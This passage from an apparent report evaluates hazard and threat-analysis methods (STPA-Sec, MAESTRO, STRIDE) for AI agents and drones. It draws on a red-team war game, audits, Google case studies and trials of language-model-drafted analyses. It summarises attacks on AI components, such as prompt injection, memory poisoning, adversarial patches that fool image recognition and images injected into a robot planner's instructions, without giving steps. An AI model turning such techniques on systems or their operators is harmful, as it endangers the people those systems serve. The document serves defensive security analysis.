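The blue team foresaw fewer than half of the attacks, even though it had a systematic method and a diagram of its own system. The diagram could prompt the team to ask how a camera's feedback might be false, but it could not show that a printed pattern can confuse a vision model. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), which applied STPA to the design of secure data centres, reached a similar conclusion that a general design could be refined accurately only with subject experts.

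But the red team found those eleven attacks using a version of the same method, even though it knew less about the system. It started from the harm it wanted to cause and worked out which unsafe commands would produce it. A blue team could do the same by having some members play the attacker before the design is final. The exercise cannot show how much of the red team's success came from the method. The red team may have known more about attacking drones or spent longer on the task, and no red team worked without STPA-Sec for comparison.

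The number of missed attacks is also an imperfect measure of the defence, because a good constraint, like the travel agent's ban on duplicate payments, can stop attacks that nobody foresaw. Eleven attacks were surprises and only ten attacks in total worked even partly, so at least one surprise failed, although it could have been the irrelevant one.

The totals also don't show how much foresight helped. At one extreme, all ten anticipated attacks failed and ten of the eleven surprises worked at least partly, which would make foresight extremely valuable. At the other, all ten anticipated attacks worked at least partly and every surprise failed, so foresight achieved nothing. The second case is less likely because the diversion succeeded with no defence against it.

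Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks and develop mitigations. Ten of the 21 attacks were anticipated, which gives some support to the claim about anticipation. The claim about mitigations depends on how many of those ten attacks the mitigations stopped.

### Whether a threat catalogue would have helped

Threat catalogues are an obvious source of the missing knowledge. The MITRE Corporation maintains two large ones, ATT&CK for conventional cyberattacks and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. Walsh and colleagues list 20 of the 21 attacks. The following table is this report's own attempt to sort those 20 by type and match them to sources where a defender could have read about them.

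| Type of attack | Number | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI models: prompt injection, memory poisoning, deception of image recognition | 5 | ATLAS; OWASP's lists |
| Overload of the operator, the computers or the battery | 3 | OWASP's lists; ATT&CK |
| Interference with navigation, sensors or radio | 6 | Surveys of robot security |
| Disguise, diversion, physical obstacles and bad conditions | 6 | Mostly people who guard bases or fly drones |

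On this sorting, ATLAS, ATT&CK and OWASP's lists cover eight of the attacks, or nine if they also cover the unlisted one, so the blue team could not have found all eleven it missed from these sources alone. With surveys of robot security as well, it might have found all eleven, but only if it had already thought of the disguises and diversions itself.

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) also needed several sources when they modelled the threats to a ground robot that uses a language model to plan its actions, in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*. They found that no single catalogue adequately covered the robot's computers, its perception and its language model, so they drew on ATT&CK, ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications, supplemented by robotics surveys and published demonstrations of attacks.

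Nagaraja and colleagues also needed a diagram, and theirs shows how data moves through the system. They applied the STRIDE checklist at six points where data crosses a trust boundary, and at several of these they found threats from all three catalogues. They then traced attack chains through to the robot's movements. In one, an image from the environment becomes part of the instructions that the language model follows. In another, nothing independently checks the meaning of a plan between the user's request and the robot's motors. Their model has only one robot, so it would not prompt a blue team to consider the diversion of two drones, or one operator being flooded with alerts from a whole swarm.

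Catalogues may also be strongest on the threats this blue team needed least help with. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes ATLAS as strong on prompt injection that spreads between agents, and as the most comprehensive catalogue it reviewed for threats to models and their supply chains. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham mention prompt injection, adversarial patches and poisoned training data when introducing their exercise, so the teams had probably heard of all three.

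Established methods can bring attack knowledge into STPA-Sec. Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, applied three methods to the same model of a ship and suggested using the threats found with STRIDE as an input to STPA-Sec. For example, a command to start the ship's ballast pump can be right or dangerous depending on the depth of the water. An analyst using STRIDE would consider tampering, and so would ask who could alter the water level in that command. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds data flows and guide words to STPA-Sec, and compares the extended method with the ordinary one on a digital car key.

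In the drone case, a defender could start with the missing alert and use a catalogue to look for possible causes at each point in its control loop. These would include an adversarial patch at the camera, false records in the agent's memory, and too many alerts on the operator's screen. Finding the disguise and the diversion would still require someone who knows how intruders behave.

### From the model to the whole system

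The institute had in mind a weakness of AI red teaming, which tends to overlook the system around the AI component. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 99 papers about red-teaming AI and 69 about red-teaming conventional computer systems. All the AI papers reported attacks on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues argue that real attackers ignore this division and take the easiest route.

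Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec steers red teams towards the whole system, including how its components depend on one another, and towards the losses that matter most. The list of attacks fits that conclusion, since only five of the 20 target an AI model by the sorting above. The others target the sensors, the radio, the battery, the operator's attention or the rules the drones follow.

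The red team's starting point probably explains much of this. Its five responsibilities describe what the system does, without reference to a model. A person, a simple program or a language model could "determine mission plan", so an attacker who begins there has no reason to try a malicious prompt first. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also draws on systems theory in calling for red teaming of whole systems as well as models.

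The evidence for the shift is weak because the comparison is with published papers about other systems. Many AI red teams test a chatbot, which has few parts besides the model. A drone also has rotors, a battery and a radio, and almost any attacker would think to attack those. A better test would be to give the same swarm to a second red team that does not use STPA-Sec and count how many of its attacks target the models.

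Neither team used a layered framework, so the exercise measures how STPA-Sec performed but does not compare it with MAESTRO. A MAESTRO user could easily place the poisoned memory in layer 2 and the flood of alerts in layer 5. The diversion has no obvious layer, but MAESTRO's step for cross-layer threats might have led an analyst to it. To find out, the institute could give a second blue team MAESTRO, the same drones and the same time, and have one red team attack both designs.

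## Cost and repeatability in audits and trials

The drone war game showed what two teams could find with STPA-Sec, but not what the method costs or how a team can fail at it. Thomas and Young (2026) describe one such failure in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*. A government had funded a multi-year effort to apply STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the results disappointed the sponsor. Thomas and Young audited the project to help officials decide whether to continue, change or pause it.

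### An audit with 57 zeros

The auditors reviewed the project's control structures, hazards, unsafe control actions (UCAs) and scenarios, and interviewed the team and the programme office. They then scored the work on a 70-item worksheet based on J3307, a standard from the engineering body SAE that defines what a team must do to claim it has carried out STPA.

| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
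| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| None | Not applicable | 2 |

That is 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%. The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the activities that the standard requires.

Thomas and Young give three main reasons. The project had no experienced facilitator to set its scope and pace and check its quality, the team had no formal STPA training, and nobody had written a plan for reviews, participation and quality assurance. They add that without the audit, stakeholders might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work".

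Thomas and Young point out that SAE published the standard only in March 2025, so the team may have done much of its work before these criteria existed. But the date probably doesn't explain the whole score, because the *STPA Handbook* set out the method's four steps in 2018. A team that followed those steps would probably have scored above zero on more than 11 of the 68 applicable items.

The auditors also have an interest in the answer, since Young created STPA-Sec and Thomas co-developed STPA. Their remedies include training, facilitators and certified practitioners, and Thomas himself teaches STPA and facilitates projects. Their diagnosis may well be right, but a neutral auditor might have given more weight to the failure of capable engineers, with years of funding, to carry out the method. If STPA requires expert help, its cost should include that help.

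The audit covers only one project, so it can't show that a facilitator would have rescued the project. The worksheet also measures whether the team followed the procedure, not whether the team found the system's real hazards.

### Thirty minutes or two weeks

MAESTRO's *Quickstart* is designed to produce a usable threat model in 30 minutes. The analyst spends five minutes each on the business context, the layers and the trust boundaries, ten on threats, and five on mitigations. The result is a list of 10 to 15 threats, with at least one way to prevent and one way to detect each serious threat. The *Quickstart* states that this is not a complete threat model.

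The ten minutes for threats are tight. The checklist has 27 entries, and for each relevant one the analyst records what would happen, who would do it and how, its impact and its severity. An analyst with 12 threats to record has 50 seconds for each. The guide advises analysts to concentrate on layers 1, 3, 4 and 6, but its entries for gaps in the logs and overwhelmed human reviewers are in layer 5, so someone in a hurry could overlook the finance manager and the reviewer in the expense system. Even so, half an hour is probably enough to notice that the expense agent can apply an outdated policy, because stale data is on the checklist.

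Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of STPA training, followed by a first project with a facilitator. They cite as a success a US Air Force team that followed these steps in about one to two weeks, before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. They don't give the team's size or the number of hazards it found.

These times cover different amounts of work. The starter guide is a first pass, and the full MAESTRO process in the playbook has ten phases, which must take far longer than half an hour. But a team with only an afternoon can get something useful from MAESTRO, whereas a team new to STPA would spend that time learning basic concepts such as control actions.

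### Google's pilot and a missing road closure

Google's staff have published several accounts of how much work STPA takes in a software company. The company first used the method in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot on service reliability that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis in advance. Even at one day a week each, the engineers would have spent about 350 hours on the pilot. The incidents had presumably already happened, and a dangerous defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an outage.

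A later analysis came before any outage. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe a Google Maps system that copies road closures from an outside supplier. The analysis took 26 engineer hours. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, report that it found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved and was ready to ship. One of the flaws works like this:

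1. The supplier's first list has two closures, I-95 and 14th Street, and the map shows both.
2. The second list adds 25th Street. The software compares the two lists and sends a command to create the new closure, but the closure never appears on the map.
3. The third list drops I-95. The software compares it with the second list and deletes I-95 from the map. Because 25th Street is on both lists, the software finds no change and never tries again.

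The map would keep showing drivers a closed road as open. According to Klein and colleagues, every component operated as designed. In the software's process model, the map matched the supplier's last list, and the software received no feedback to correct this. The travel agent made the opposite mistake when it paid twice. Klein and colleagues' revised diagram adds a feedback arrow that reports the closures on the map to the software.

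Thomas and colleagues estimate that finding the seven flaws in testing or after launch would have taken weeks or months. They also say that the analysis prevented a major outage across a region, but nobody can verify this because the outage didn't happen. The people who report these savings also promote STPA inside Google, and the 26 hours presumably exclude the time they spent learning the method.

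Larger systems take longer to analyse. In a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google staff wrote that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios. They also describe a 2021 outage. A program that trims unused computing quotas received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a cut. It waited several weeks as a precaution so that someone could intervene, but the delay was useless because no one was told that the cut was coming. The quota fell and the service ran short of resources. They say engineers often understand feedback paths less well than control paths, and the missing notification is a good example.

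STPA can also be done on a small scale. In *STPA for program management*, Ram and Holthaus (2025) applied it to a programme that curates training materials on generative AI for Google's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 hours in total. They traced uneven participation by the company's divisions partly to weak support from leaders, and proposed better status reports to those leaders. Ram and Holthaus describe the analysis as accurate but not exhaustive.

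### Courses that few people put into practice

Google had the most trouble with training. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a first class of 40 people in 2021 and several redesigns since. Software engineers found the Mars Polar Lander example interesting but couldn't see how it applied to their own systems, so the instructors switched to examples from Google.

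A two-day workshop on control structures had seven participants, each with a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each system to give useful advice. Participants also found it hard to choose the right level of detail. This difficulty is serious because a diagram that is too coarse can hide a feedback path, as the single box for the codebase did in the analysis of the coding agent.

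A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google's next attempt is a set of short videos with templates, so that engineers start their own analysis while they learn and an expert joins later. This fits Thomas and Young's diagnosis that a team needs a facilitator as well as a course. It also means the number of available experts limits how many agents a company can analyse.

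Small diagrams help keep the work manageable. Holthaus says that a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, and shows one with only four that immediately revealed missing feedback. For contrast, Holthaus includes a data-flow diagram with 33 boxes and asks readers where they would start looking.

### A trial with 21 students

The accounts so far come from people who teach or promote STPA, and none includes a control group. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, the analyst lists how each component could fail and works out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

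The 21 students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

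On average, STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements, which works out to slightly less time per requirement. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use, but they were less sure that STPA's diagrams were easy to draw.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the true answers that someone finds. They had no list of true answers, and instead divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three shares add up to 100%, which suggests that they counted a requirement twice if students found it with two methods. The row therefore shows how much each method led students to write down. Longer lists may well contain more of the real hazards, but the experiment didn't test that.

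The groups also had only two hours for each task. They used 116 minutes on average with STPA, so some may have run out of time, and the method could take longer than measured. The results come from nine group reports, three for each method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's research group was also developing software for STPA.

The findings only partly apply to agents. Novices who analyse an agent will probably also take longer and write more with STPA than with a component checklist. But none of the three systems included a language model or a memory that the system writes itself, and their commands were few and fixed. A door controller can open or close a door, whereas a coding agent can run almost any shell command, so its analyst has to decide which commands to group together. The experiment, like the comparisons Leveson and Thomas cite, provides little evidence of how STPA would perform against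 STRIDE or MAESTRO.

Neither this experiment nor the projects at Google and in government tested MAESTRO against STPA. In a direct trial, the organisers could train two groups equally, one in each method, plant flaws in an agent's design, and count how many each group found. This would not need a red team like the one in the war game. The flaws would have to include some suited to STPA, such as a duplicate check that returns its result too late, and some suited to MAESTRO, such as an unsigned container image.

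Planted flaws test only for problems that the organisers have thought of. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests instead comparing the causes that an analysis identified with the hazards reported over the system's lifetime. A company could do this by keeping both a MAESTRO worksheet and a table of UCAs for one agent, and noting after every incident which of them had included it. The company would have to update both whenever it changed the agent's model or tools, so that the comparison still applied to the current system.

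### When two analysts disagree

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and list different hazards. Choosing the losses, the system boundary and the controllers takes judgement. They regard such variation as normal for these methods, which are meant to let others inspect those judgements. They didn't measure how large the differences would be.

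MAESTRO's users also disagree, as they did over which layer a poisoned tool description or a forged agent card belongs in. This can send a threat to the wrong team, but the threat is still on the list. Disagreement over a control structure can be worse, because an analyst who leaves out a command, as with the expense agent's "send email", won't identify any UCAs for it. MAESTRO's checklist at least ensures that two novices consider the same 27 threats.

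Language models can repeat an analysis many times cheaply. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues had five models apply STPA to an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. Their software creates a slot for each combination of command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill every slot or explain why that type doesn't apply to the command.

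The results still varied widely, from 45 UCAs per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the gap probably comes from the previous step, in which each model wrote its own control structure. At four slots per command, 183 UCAs require about 46 commands, while 45 require about 12. Filling the slots makes an analysis complete only for the commands on the diagram.

The number of unsafe control actions (UCAs) varied less between runs of the same model than between models. Tetteh and colleagues reran four of the models with different random seeds, and in 11 of 12 cases the standard deviation of the number of UCAs was at most 12% of the average. But the UCAs themselves may have differed between runs, and checking whether they did is surprisingly hard.

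An early version of their tool compared items by name and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The current version divides the number of meaningful words two items share by the number of distinct meaningful words in the two combined, and treats the items as a match if the result is above 0.4. "The agent pays a claim twice" and "The bot issues a duplicate reimbursement" describe the same problem but score zero because they share no meaningful words. When Tetteh and colleagues compared items by meaning instead, the match rate for most kinds of item was 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

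Two analyses can look mostly different or mostly alike depending on how somebody matches them. A trial with human analysts would face the same problem, so its organisers should choose the matching rule before they see any results.

### How the lists grow

STPA produces many entries even for small systems. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. With four types of UCA for each action and four kinds of loss scenario for each UCA, the analysis has 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios.

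By their own arithmetic, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 for each, although they call the growth potentially exponential. The real number can be higher. Carlucci and colleagues had about 250 scenarios for seven commands, or roughly 36 each. At that rate, 20 commands would produce about 700 scenarios, and an engineer who spent five minutes on each would need about 60 hours to read them.

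The number of commands can grow faster than the number of agents. If every agent can give one kind of command to every other agent, three agents have six commands and ten have 90. At 16 scenarios per command, that is 96 scenarios for three agents and 1,440 for ten. Layered methods can also produce more recommendations than people can use, as the TITO scanner did with its 204 for one agent.

Mylius argues that a developer could reuse many parts of an analysis for other deployments and products, and that a control structure makes it easier to see which commands a change affects. A team can also begin with its most serious losses and stop there. Somebody then has to act on the findings, and Thomas and Young warn that long spreadsheets are not enough. They advise teams to present stakeholders with the most important findings, the value of each one, and what it would cost to fix the problem later.

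### Drafts by language models

A language model could reduce the work by drafting the unsafe control actions and scenarios. Mylius argues that STPA, like other systematic methods, suits this because it divides the analysis into small, well-defined tasks and records how each result connects to a hazard.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested the idea on the handbook's aircraft brake example. They gave GPT-4o the control structure, losses and hazards, and asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the UCAs (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as both correct and useful.

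The reported success rate for scenarios is too high. The list of hazards included some from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The raters accepted all 22, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a scenario need only link to a hazard. But an engineer who wanted to make the brakes safer would have little use for such scenarios. Counting those 22 as failures lowers the success rate to 27 out of 50, or 54%. That is close to the results of earlier studies they cite, in which about half or less of the output was correct.

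The raters also judged only what the model wrote, so the test doesn't show which hazards the model missed. The handbook is public, so the example may have been in the model's training data.

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes from a model, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a type of UCA, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 specific rules to the model's instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. Adding a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

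Stronger models also help. When the tool analysed a description of itself, a weaker pair of models recovered three of the eight rules the tool's designers derived for governing such tools, and a stronger pair recovered all eight. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one could probably do better.

Even when the drafts are better, someone still has to check them. In one of Tetteh and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek's answers for eight slots were cut off, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The tool also logged the problem, but an engineer who read only the table could conclude that those commands were safe. Someone who has to check 183 UCAs is in much the same position as the expense reviewer with 60 claims a day.

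The drafting also speeds up the later steps of STPA, but several of the worst omissions in the earlier cases came in the first two, when an analyst left out a loss, a command or a box. Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave those first two steps to people. Tetteh and colleagues let a model propose their contents, but their tool can also run several models on the same system and show an engineer where they disagree. For an agent, this comparison may be most useful for the control structure. If one model lists "send email" among the expense agent's commands and another doesn't, an engineer can settle the question in a minute, before anyone writes a UCA.
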